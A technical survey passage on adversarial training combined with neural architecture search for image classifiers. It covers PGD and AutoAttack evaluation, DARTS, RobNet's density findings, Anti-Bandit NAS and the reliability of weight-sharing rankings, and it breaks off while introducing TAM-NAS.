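# Adversarial training of sub-networks and architecture parameters

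## Background: adversarial training and architecture search

Adversarial training of sub-networks and architecture parameters is a family of methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. Ordinary adversarial training fits a network's weights, the trainable numbers inside operations such as convolution filters, to images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The network's structure, which is the set of operations it contains and how they connect, stays fixed. The methods in this family make the structure part of training too. Some train smaller networks cut out of one large network, while others learn which connections to delete or adjust continuous numbers that describe an architecture. They combine research on adversarial robustness and neural architecture search, and they use terms from both fields, which has caused some confusion about what a given method defends against. Nearly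 all of the evidence comes from classifying images with small alterations.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as any valid image within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class. Applying this definition requires choosing a distance measure and a value for ε.

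On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually use the l-infinity distance with ε = 8/255. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference between any two corresponding colour intensities. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 intensities, each between 0 and 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every one by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Together, many small, well-chosen changes can have a large effect on the model's output, even though a person would hardly notice them.

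The network's own gradient supplies the directions. Let L(w, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a network with weights w gives the correct label y a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss responds to each intensity and moves every intensity the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

One step can be enough to ruin an unprotected network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy, and FGSM brought it down to 6.4%. (The limit there was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far looser than 8/255.)

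FGSM assumes that the loss rises in a straight line all the way to the edge of the permitted region, which is often false. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₜ, y)) )

Here η is the step size, and the projection Π moves any intensity outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, an intensity that was 120 in the original image may range from 112 to 128. If it is now 127, the step size is 2 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. PGD-k denotes the attack with k such steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point inside the permitted region.

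### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem with an attacker inside it:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on a given image, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average loss low under these perturbations. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then takes one gradient step on the weights using the perturbed images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that this step reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

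This procedure, applied to one fixed architecture, is weight-level adversarial training, the baseline for everything that follows. A seven-step attack requires seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly (its clean accuracy). Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20, with the same weights and ε each time. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is specified, and a gain of two or three points can disappear when the attack uses more steps.

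Training against FGSM alone would take much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε the network overfitted to FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. This problem, now usually called catastrophic overfitting, still occurs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, the method completed all four runs on CIFAR-10 without collapsing and reached 50.45% robust accuracy with ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. Only multi-step PGD training scored higher in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

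### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

The 50.45% figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled because PGD often made defences look more robust than they were. They attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident in the right answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this failure without changing any of the network's decisions.

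AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers can't make their own model look more robust by choosing weak settings.

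AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, while the model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD figures are therefore best read as upper estimates, which matters for research on robust architectures because many of its main results rest on PGD. AutoAttack's figures are also upper estimates, since an untried attack might do better, but they are much harder to inflate by accident.

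*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists at ε = 8/255. Their average accuracy was 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model, a very large network, reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of the same or a closely related architecture trained normally.

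### Why the architecture might matter

The min-max objective treats the architecture as fixed, but how low the worst-case loss can go depends on the architecture. Mądry and colleagues observed this dependence when they varied network size. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Their smallest networks assigned every image to one class when trained against PGD, though the same networks could learn the task well from unmodified images. Wider networks did better against the same attack.

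Two networks with the same number of weights can differ in the position of their convolutions and the connections between their layers. Designers have little theory to guide their choice of architecture. Neural architecture search automates that choice.

### Cells, supernets and shared weights

*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) defines architecture search as finding, within a given computing budget, the architecture in a specified search space that reaches the highest validation accuracy after training. Validation accuracy is accuracy on images not used to train the weights. Searching over entire networks is slow, so most methods search for a small building block, called a cell, and stack copies of it.

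A cell is a graph without loops. Its nodes are intermediate results, which in an image network are feature maps, and each edge applies an operation to one node's feature map and passes the result to a later node. A node adds up the results from its incoming edges. The search chooses the operation for each edge from a short list of candidates. In the widely used search space of *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), the eight candidates are four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, the identity (which passes the feature map on unchanged) and zero (which passes on nothing, as if there were no edge). Each cell has two input nodes, four intermediate nodes and one output node. Every intermediate node can take input from all the nodes before it, which makes 14 edges to decide. The search designs two cells, a normal one and one that shrinks the feature maps.

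Early architecture search methods required a lot of computation because they trained each candidate architecture separately. Liu and colleagues cite 2,000 GPU days for one search by reinforcement learning and 3,150 for one by evolution. Adversarial training would multiply these figures several times.

The supernet made architecture search practical by reducing the computation it needs. A supernet is one large network that keeps every candidate operation on every edge, so each architecture in the search space is a sub-network obtained by switching the other operations off. The sub-networks share weights, so if two of them have the same convolution on the same edge, they use the same filter there, and training one changes the other. The saving grows quickly with the number of candidate operations. A single cell with 14 edges and eight operations per edge stores only 112 operations, but there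 are more than four trillion ways to pick one operation for each edge.

Shared weights are a compromise because no sub-network gets weights fitted to it alone. Supernet searches usually depend on sub-networks that score well with inherited weights also scoring well when trained separately. White and colleagues report that studies have found evidence both for and against this, and that it is hard to predict whether it will hold in a particular case.

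### Differentiable search

A supernet still leaves the problem of choosing among trillions of sub-networks. DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, turns the choice into one that gradient descent can make. Each candidate operation o on an edge gets an architecture parameter αₒ, an unrestricted real number. During the search the edge applies all of its operations at once and mixes the results in proportions that a softmax function computes from the parameters:

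mixed output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

The proportions are positive and sum to one. Suppose an edge has three candidate operations with parameters 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. At one position in the feature map, the incoming value is 2.0 and the convolution turns it into 3.0.

| Operation | α | Share in the mixture | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 1.0 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 1.64 |
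| Identity | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| Zero | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Whole edge | | 1.00 | | 2.30 |

Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit this output rises. Gradient descent then raises α for operations whose output is above the mixture's 2.30 and lowers it for those whose output is below, so here only the convolution's α rises. With a step size of 1, the parameters move to about 1.19, 0.45 and −0.64, and the shares to 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10. In a real search, the gradient combines the effects at every position and over a whole batch of images.

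The weights inside the convolution have to be learned at the same time, and the two sets of numbers have different jobs. DARTS divides the data into a training part and a validation part and poses a two-level problem:

minimise over α: L_val(ŵ(α), α)

where ŵ(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

In words, the goal is to find the architecture that does best on the validation images once its weights have fitted the training images. Solving this exactly would mean training the supernet to completion after every small change to α. DARTS instead alternates between a gradient step on α using the validation loss and one on w using the training loss. When it updates α, it approximates ŵ(α) by the weights one training step ahead of the current ones, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also points out. A variant that needs less computation skips this step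 and treats the current weights as optimal, but it found worse architectures in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents differentiable search as the same relaxation and alternation.

### From a mixture back to a network

The search ends with a mixture of operations on every edge, and discretisation turns these mixtures into one concrete architecture for deployment. It selects the operation with the largest share on each edge, which is the convolution on the example edge. DARTS excludes the zero operation from this selection because its parameter mostly affects the scale of a node's output, and a later normalisation step cancels that effect. For image networks, each node then keeps only its two strongest incoming edges, which reduces the cell from 14 edges to eight. An edge can therefore be removed even when one of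 its operations has by far the largest share.

Discretisation changes the network's outputs abruptly. After the update above, the example edge produced about 2.42, and with the convolution alone it produces 3.0. Similar jumps occur throughout the network at once, and the shared weights have adapted to the mixture. Chen and Hsieh (2020), in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, found that a small shift in α could cut a DARTS supernet's validation accuracy from over 90% to below 10%, and discretisation is usually a large shift.

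Retraining repairs some of the damage. Liu and colleagues discarded the weights from the search, built a larger network from the chosen cells and trained it from scratch. The network had 3.3 million weights and an error rate of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, after a search of a few GPU days. Retraining cannot make up for a poor choice of architecture, though, and discarding the shared weights also discards any resistance to attack they acquired during the search. A retrained network's robustness depends on its architecture and how it was retrained, so a fair test of a robust search has to retrain the competing architectures with the same adversarial training.

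### Four meanings of adversarial training at the architecture level

Researchers began combining adversarial training with architecture search around 2019. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020), whose own method maximises explicit measures of robustness, summarised the earlier work as adversarial training of "randomly sampled sub-architectures" and "differentiable architecture variables". The two papers it was describing defend against different things, although the wording suggests one technique applied to two kinds of object.

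The sampled sub-architectures come from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019), where each architecture parameter is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). For each batch of images, the method randomly switches off part of the supernet, runs PGD on the images against the remaining sub-network, and updates the shared weights on the perturbed images. The attack perturbs the images, as in weight-level adversarial training.

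The differentiable architecture variables come from Chen and Hsieh, whose method leaves the input images unchanged. Before each weight update, it looks for the small shift in the architecture parameters α that raises the training loss most, then trains the weights to perform well under that shift. On the example edge, such a shift might move the shares of convolution and identity from 0.55 and 0.33 to 0.43 and 0.45, which lowers the output from 2.30 to 2.19 for the same incoming feature map. The mathematics is familiar, including a seven-step PGD attack within an l-infinity limit, but the aim is a supernet that still performs well after discretisation. Chen and Hsieh mention robustness to altered inputs only as an analogy. Altering an image does not change α, so any protection against altered images would be a side effect.

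Two other objectives have similar names. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained network and learns a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that marks which connections to keep. It holds the weights fixed, chooses the mask by its loss on adversarial images under a limit on how many connections may remain, and then fine-tunes the remaining weights. Other researchers have added adversarial images to DARTS itself, so that the attack influences α. One example is RNAS, which compares a network's outputs on natural and adversarial images during the search, according to the overview *HERCULES* (2026).

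The table lists the four objectives in the same notation, without the averages over images. The position of δ shows what the attacker can change, and the variable under "min" is what training adjusts in response.

| | Perturbed | Updated | Core objective | Example | Intended protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Input images | Shared weights of sampled sub-networks | min_w E_α max_δ L(w, α; x + δ) | Guo and colleagues | Against altered images |
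| (b) | Input images | Mask over connections | min_m max_δ L(w ⊙ m; x + δ) | Sehwag and colleagues | Against altered images, in a smaller network |
| (c) | Architecture parameters α | Shared weights | min_w max_δ L(w, α + δ; x) | Chen and Hsieh | Against loss of accuracy at discretisation |
| (d) | Input images | Architecture parameters α | min_α max_δ L(ŵ(α), α; x + δ) | RNAS, as described in *HERCULES* | Against altered images, through the choice of architecture |

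## Adversarially training randomly sampled sub-networks

Guo and colleagues wanted to learn which features of an architecture make a network robust. Because adversarially training a thousand different networks would have taken far too long, they adversarially trained a single supernet, sampled a thousand sub-networks from it and looked for patterns among the more robust ones. They used those patterns to choose a few architectures, the RobNets, which they trained individually and compared with standard networks.

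### How RobNet trains its supernet

RobNet's cell has the same 14 edges as a DARTS cell, but far fewer possible operations. To make adversarial training less demanding, Guo and colleagues kept only a 3×3 separable convolution (a convolution split into two steps to reduce computation), the identity and zero. They also let an edge apply both the convolution and the identity and add the results. Each edge therefore has two architecture parameters, one for the convolution and one for the identity. A parameter is 1 if the edge uses that operation and 0 if it doesn't, so setting both to 0 gives the zero operation.

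That gives four possible states per edge and 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible cells. Some are wired like ResNet, whose blocks add their input to their output, and others like DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

Training begins with all 28 architecture parameters set to 1, which gives the complete supernet. For each batch, the training program sets a random selection of them to 0, attacks the remaining sub-network with PGD-7, and takes one gradient step on that sub-network's weights. It sets all the parameters back to 1 before the next batch.

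A filter on a switched-off connection gets no update from that batch. Because the active connections change from batch to batch, the filters cannot come to depend on one another's presence, so removing some of them later does less damage. *HERCULES* separates RobNet from the robust searches that extend DARTS. The main difference is that RobNet only draws its architecture parameters at random and never adjusts them by gradient descent.

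Training has to recompute the attack for each new sub-network because PGD follows the gradient of one particular network. A perturbation that exploits certain filters may do little to a sub-network in which those filters are off, and training on it would resemble training against a weak attack. Attacks transferred between the finished networks did lose strength. ResNet-18 classified 45.1% of images correctly under PGD-100 computed on itself, 54.3% when the attack was computed on a second, separately trained ResNet-18, and 59.4% when it was computed on a RobNet. Sub-networks of one supernet share weights, so attacks probably transfer better between them, but some loss is still likely. Recomputing the attack adds no computation, since ordinary adversarial training also computes a new attack for every batch.

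After training the supernet, Guo and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned each sampled candidate's inherited weights for three epochs (passes through the training images). They then measured each candidate's accuracy on validation images under PGD. Fine-tuning greatly improved the candidates' robust accuracy.

### Density and robustness

The 1,000 randomly sampled architectures had a mean robust accuracy of 50.3%. Most were close to that figure, but a considerable number were far below it. To find out what distinguished them, Guo and colleagues defined an architecture's density as the number of connections switched on divided by the number possible:

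D = Σ α / |E|

They reported a strong correlation between density and robust accuracy. They then labelled the 300 most robust architectures +1 and the 300 least robust −1, and trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the 28 architecture parameters. The classifier fitted 98.7% of the labels. Almost all of its weights were positive, so switching on almost any connection moved the prediction towards "robust".

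The classifier's 98.7% accuracy was measured on the same 600 architectures it was trained on. Memorisation is unlikely to explain it, though, because a linear rule with 28 weights can usually fit arbitrary labels on only up to about 60 points. Leaving out the middle 400 architectures is a bigger limitation, because telling the best from the worst is much easier than ranking architectures that all work reasonably well. Some of the sparse architectures may barely work at all. If each architecture parameter is 1 with probability one half, about one sample in twelve has an intermediate node with no input.

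Denser sub-networks are also larger, because every added convolution brings more weights, and Mądry and colleagues had already observed that larger networks tend to be more robust. *RobArch* (2023) found the same general trend across many architectures, although its small model was more robust than a WideResNet with almost five times as many parameters. When Guo and colleagues grouped sub-networks by their number of convolutions, the groups had clearly different robust accuracy.

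Density may still have an effect apart from parameter count. Half of the linear classifier's weights belong to identity connections, which have no trainable parameters, so parameter count alone cannot explain why nearly all the weights are positive. Guo and colleagues also pointed to DenseNet-121, which reached 47.5% robust accuracy with 7 million parameters, while a WideResNet reached 46.9% with 36 million. That comparison is weak evidence, because the two networks differ in many ways besides density.

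A later benchmark, *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), avoids shared weights by separately training all 6,466 distinct architectures in a small search space, using PGD-7 and three random seeds for each dataset. Each cell has six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations, including zero. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the most robust architecture at each number of zeroed edges, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

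| Zeroed edges (of six) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

Removing two edges lowers the best architecture's score by little more than one point, while removing four lowers it by over 16. Clean accuracy falls too, so the sparsest cells are poor classifiers in general. Density seems to matter mainly because it avoids badly underconnected networks. The ten best architectures in the benchmark mostly use 3×3 convolutions, but they usually use the identity on one particular edge of the six, so adding convolutions everywhere is not the best policy even in this small space.

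### Where to put the convolutions

Guo and colleagues next asked where to place a limited number of convolutions. They distinguished direct edges, which connect a node to the next node, from skip edges, which jump over at least one node. Across the 1,000 architectures, convolutions on direct edges contributed more to robust accuracy than those on skip edges.

They then sampled 100 architectures in each of three size groups: fewer than seven convolutions, eight to ten, and more than eleven. In the small and medium groups, architectures with a larger share of their convolutions on direct edges tended to be more robust. The pattern was unclear in the large group, where they suspected that dense connections mattered more. This analysis controls for size better than the density analysis, but only roughly, because the number of convolutions still varies within each group.

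### Comparing feature flow on clean and attacked images

In the networks discussed so far, every cell had the same structure. Guo and colleagues also tried a "cell-free" space, in which each cell can have a different structure. With L cells, that space has roughly (10⁸)^L architectures, and a thousand samples cover almost none of it. They therefore looked for a measurement that could reject weak candidates before fine-tuning.

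The measurement compares what a cell does to a clean image with what it does to the attacked version. For each pair of an input channel a and an output channel b, it multiplies their values at every position in the feature map and averages the products:

G[a, b] = (1 / hw) Σ F_in[a] · F_out[b]

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature map, and the sum runs over its positions. These sums form the flow of solution procedure (FSP) matrix. The FSP distance is the squared difference between the clean and adversarial matrices, averaged over images.

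For example, a cell might have one input channel, one output channel and two positions. On the clean image the inputs are 1 and 3 and the outputs are 2 and 0, so the matrix has the single entry (1×2 + 3×0)/2 = 1. If the attack changes only the outputs, to 2 and 2, the entry becomes 4 and the distance is (4 − 1)² = 9.

In 50 sampled architectures, a larger FSP distance in the deeper cells was associated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The gap is an imperfect target, because a network with 60% clean and 45% robust accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 80% and 50% but is less robust. In the extreme case, a network that ignores its input has an FSP distance of zero. The distance can help discard candidates that an attack disrupts badly, but the final choice has to be based on some measure of accuracy.

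### The RobNets and their results

For the three cell-based RobNets, Guo and colleagues kept only architectures with a density of at least 0.5 and a proportion of direct convolutions above 0.5. They sampled 50 of these for each size group and fine-tuned them for three epochs. The architectures with the highest robust accuracy in their groups became RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large. RobNet-large-v2 uses the same cell as RobNet-large but has more channels and cells.

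Guo and colleagues found RobNet-free by randomly sampling 300 architectures from the cell-free space. They fine-tuned the 68 whose FSP distance, averaged over the last ten cells, was at most 0.006, and kept the most robust one. They described the RobNets as representative architectures and did not claim they were the best in the space. They did not train a comparison group without the filters, so it is unclear from the results how much the density rule or the FSP threshold contributed beyond picking the best of several dozen candidates.

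They then trained the RobNets and several standard networks on CIFAR-10 with the same PGD-7 procedure. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.4% | 45.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.7% | 47.5% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 | 78.1% | 48.1% |
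| RobNet-medium | 5.66 | 78.3% | 49.0% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 85.7% | 50.3% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.8% | 52.6% |

RobNet-free beat the best standard network by 5.1 points, and the advantage persisted when Guo and colleagues increased the attack to 1,000 steps. Making RobNet-large almost five times bigger added only one point of robust accuracy but seven points of clean accuracy.

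The architectures chosen on CIFAR-10 also did well on other datasets after adversarial training on each one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, RobNet-free reached 55.6% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 46.1% for ResNet-18. The margins over ResNet-18 were smaller on CIFAR-100 (23.9% against 22.0%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.9% against 17.0%).

Guo and colleagues also tested on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, using a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and a smaller ε of 4/255. RobNet-large, with 12.8 million parameters, reached 61.3% clean accuracy and 37.1% robust accuracy under PGD-100. ResNet-50, with 23.5 million parameters, reached 60.2% and 31.8%, and ResNet-152, with 58.2 million, reached 64.4% and 36.0%. RobNet-large is therefore slightly more robust than the much larger ResNet-152, but its clean accuracy is about three percentage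 points lower.

The standard networks may have needed better training. In *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 with PGD-7 for 110 epochs, compared with Guo and colleagues' 200, and added label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. Their ResNet-18 reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 51.5% accuracy under PGD-100 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was 6.4 points higher than that of the ResNet-18 in the original comparison and only about one point below RobNet-free's published result.

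The fairest comparison uses datasets on which Ning and colleagues trained both architectures themselves. On CIFAR-100, RobNet-free reached 30.8% and ResNet-18 reached 29.7%. Both were about seven points above the figures from Guo and colleagues, so the training procedure mattered far more than the architecture. On SVHN, RobNet-free still led by a wide margin, 56.9% to 48.8%. RobNet-free therefore has an advantage on at least one dataset, but that advantage is much less general than the original results suggest.

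Parameter counts also understate how much computation the RobNets need, because separable convolutions have few weights but run at every position in the feature map. Ning and colleagues count 1,560 million floating-point operations per image for RobNet-free and 2,060 million for RobNet-large, compared with about 1,110 million for ResNet-18, which has more parameters than either.

### Do shared weights rank architectures correctly?

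Like other supernet searches, the study assumes that sub-networks with inherited weights, here briefly fine-tuned, rank in much the same order as they would if each were trained separately. Guo and colleagues relied on earlier work in which accuracy with inherited weights and accuracy after separate training almost always rose together. Other studies of non-adversarial training give this assumption less support.

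Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. *FairNAS* (2019) reported that most recent weight-sharing methods scored very poorly on it, and cited an average of 0.474 for a slower method that partly trains each candidate, which means about 74% of pairs were in the right order. Good ranking is possible, but it depends on details of the training procedure. With about 20 architectures, *RSBNet* (2021) obtained values from 0.15 to 0.75 when it varied how many sub-networks it sampled at a time during supernet training.

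Ning and colleagues examined several further complications of adversarial training in a search space with the same four states per edge as RobNet's. One concerns batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales feature maps using averages collected during training. In a supernet, these averages mix data from many sub-networks and suit none of them, so the scores of 200 sampled sub-networks were meaningless without a correction. Recomputing the averages from ten batches of images for each sub-network solved this without fine-tuning. RobNet's three epochs of fine-tuning would also refresh the averages, which may account for part of the large improvement. Ning and colleagues also tried fine-tuning for three epochs but could not reach comparable accuracies.

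Size also complicates comparisons between sub-networks, because larger ones tend to score better and the largest in a supernet can need over four times as much computation as the smallest. But designers usually widen a chosen architecture afterwards to fit their computing budget, and its advantage may then disappear. In a narrow supernet, one architecture scored 0.594 and another 0.572, averaging clean and robust accuracy. In a supernet with more than twice as many channels, the second scored higher, 0.648 against 0.636, although it needed less computation. The tendency of larger sub-networks to score better could also have inflated the correlation between density and robustness in RobNet's study, since denser sub-networks are larger.

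To address this, Ning and colleagues trained eight supernets of different widths. They scored each architecture in all eight, fitted a curve to the scores and used it to estimate the score at the desired size. When they left one supernet out and predicted its ranking from the others, the predicted and actual rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.921. Spearman correlation, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. After full retraining, though, the gain was small. At about 2,000 million operations, the architecture found with eight supernets had 53.2% robust accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 52.7% for the one found with a single supernet. The 53.2% figure varied by about half a point between training runs.

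The strength of the attack during supernet training may matter too. Ning and colleagues trained one supernet with PGD-7 and another with FGSM, then ranked 200 architectures in each, scoring them with the attack used in training. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.085. When they scored the PGD-trained supernet with FGSM instead, the correlation with its PGD ranking was 0.97, so a quick attack is good enough for scoring if the supernet has trained against a stronger one. They attribute the low correlation between the two supernets to gradient masking, in which training distorts the gradients so that a weak attack fails even though the network is not robust.

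Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, had more success with weak attacks. They searched for networks of under two million parameters, using supernets trained against attacks with one, two or ten steps. After retraining, the most robust architectures from these searches reached 29.4%, 31.8% and 31.0% accuracy respectively on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10. Xie and colleagues scored their candidates with PGD, which is less likely than FGSM to overestimate robustness when gradients are masked, and this may explain much of their disagreement with Ning and colleagues. Another difference is that Ning and colleagues compared whole rankings, while Xie and colleagues compared only the winners, and a mediocre ranking can still yield a good winner if many architectures are nearly as good as the best.

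Several results suggest that many are. Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, searched almost the same space and acknowledged that inherited weights may be unreliable, but relied on them to compare search strategies. They retrained 20 architectures found with different scoring methods, and all 20 had between 51.6% and 52.7% robust accuracy under PGD-100. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs, so a search could rank its best candidates almost at random and still produce a respectable result.

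The benchmark from Wu and colleagues provides a different check because it records how every architecture performs after separate adversarial training. The most robust architecture reached 48.2% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. Random search, which looked up the results of 150 architectures and kept the best, averaged 47.1%. Two weight-sharing searches did much worse. DARTS chose architectures with 21.3% accuracy, and AdvRush, a DARTS-based search for robust architectures, chose ones with 33.0%. Both searches choose operations through continuous architecture parameters, so their poor results are not direct evidence against RobNet, which samples and fine-tunes complete sub-networks. Random search also had an advantage because it used results from fully trained architectures. Still, the comparison shows that a search with shared weights can do worse than random search.

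None of these experiments directly tests RobNet's assumption. Ning and colleagues compared supernets with one another, and the other adversarial studies retrained only the architectures that a search had selected. A proper test would rank a broad random sample of architectures twice, once using weights from an adversarially trained supernet and once after adversarially training each architecture separately. This now takes much less compute, because the benchmark has already done the separate training for its search space and only the supernet remains to be trained. Even without such a test, RobNet's broad finding that very sparse cells do badly is fairly safe, because the benchmark supports it independently. RobNet's choice of one well-connected architecture over another is much less certain.

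### Dropping weak operations: Anti-Bandit NAS

RobNet samples sub-networks regardless of how well earlier ones performed. *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses earlier results to decide what to sample next and what to discard. Its search space is far larger than RobNet's, with six different cells, ten edges per cell and nine candidate operations per edge, which gives 9⁶⁰ combinations. The operations include denoising blocks, which smooth feature maps, and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges in an image that run in a particular direction.

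The name refers to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here each operation on each edge is a machine. The search picks one operation per edge, trains the resulting network adversarially for one epoch and measures its validation accuracy a. Every operation in that network then receives the same update to its running score m:

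m ← 0.3 m + 0.7 a

An operation's score therefore depends heavily on the other operations that happened to be in the network. To allow for this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues calculated a lower and an upper bound:

lower = m − √(2 log N / n)

upper = m + √(2 log N / n)

N is the total number of samples so far and n is the number that included the operation. The search favours operations with a low lower bound, which are those with poor scores or few trials. Convolutions need training before they work well and pooling needs none, so this is meant to avoid comparing them too early. After an average of three samples per remaining operation, the search removes the operation with the lowest upper bound from each edge. It repeats this until each edge has one operation left, which takes 132 epochs if each edge starts with nine. The result is already a concrete architecture, so there is no mixture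 of operations to discretise.

The balance between accuracy and number of trials depends on the scale of a. Suppose that after 27 samples one operation has a score of 40% from three trials and another has 45% from five. If accuracy is a fraction, their upper bounds are 1.88 and 1.60, so the search removes the second operation, despite its higher score, because it has had more trials. If accuracy is in percentage points, the bounds are 41.5 and 46.1, so the search removes the first.

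The search took only about two hours on one GPU, partly because it used FGSM with a random starting point for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues then trained the chosen architectures on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7. The best had 5.2 million parameters and reached 90.6% clean accuracy and 58.7% robust accuracy under PGD-7, compared with 50.0% for the much larger network from Mądry and colleagues. Under PGD-20, however, its robust accuracy fell about eight points to 50.5%, while the older network's fell only about four. The PGD-7 result therefore overstates the improvement. RobNet-free, which Chen and colleagues left out of their comparison, is about the same size and had reached 52.7% under PGD-20.

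Chen and colleagues noted that they reported their best figures, and that the results were unstable and took repeated trials to reach. Ning and colleagues criticised the method for training with FGSM during the search, citing their finding that an FGSM-trained supernet gave an unrelated ranking. Their experiment used a different search space, so it does not prove that Anti-Bandit NAS ranks its operations badly. Chen and colleagues compared their approach with a conventional bandit search that also removed weak operations. The conventional search found an architecture with 45.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while an anti-bandit architecture with six cells and about a third as many parameters reached 45.9%. They did not compare their approach with uniform random sampling, so it is unclear whether the scores improve on RobNet's simpler procedure.

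## Taking robust sub-networks directly from one large network

Guo and colleagues used RobNet's supernet only to choose architectures, which they then retrained individually. Someone who needs classifiers for many different devices would rather take sub-networks from the large network and use them without retraining. Some researchers have tried to make this possible by training a supernet so that its sub-networks work with the weights they inherit. Others have left the large network's weights unchanged and learned which ones to keep.

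### TAM-NAS and the search for trade-offs

Xie and colleagues designed TAM-NAS to search for tiny networks for phones. Its supernet has 16 searchable layers, each with 22 kinds of block to choose from and ten settings for the number of channels inside the block. Some blocks come from ShuffleNetV2, a small network designed by hand. Others add a non-local layer, which computes the value at each position from all positions in the feature map and can smooth out noise.

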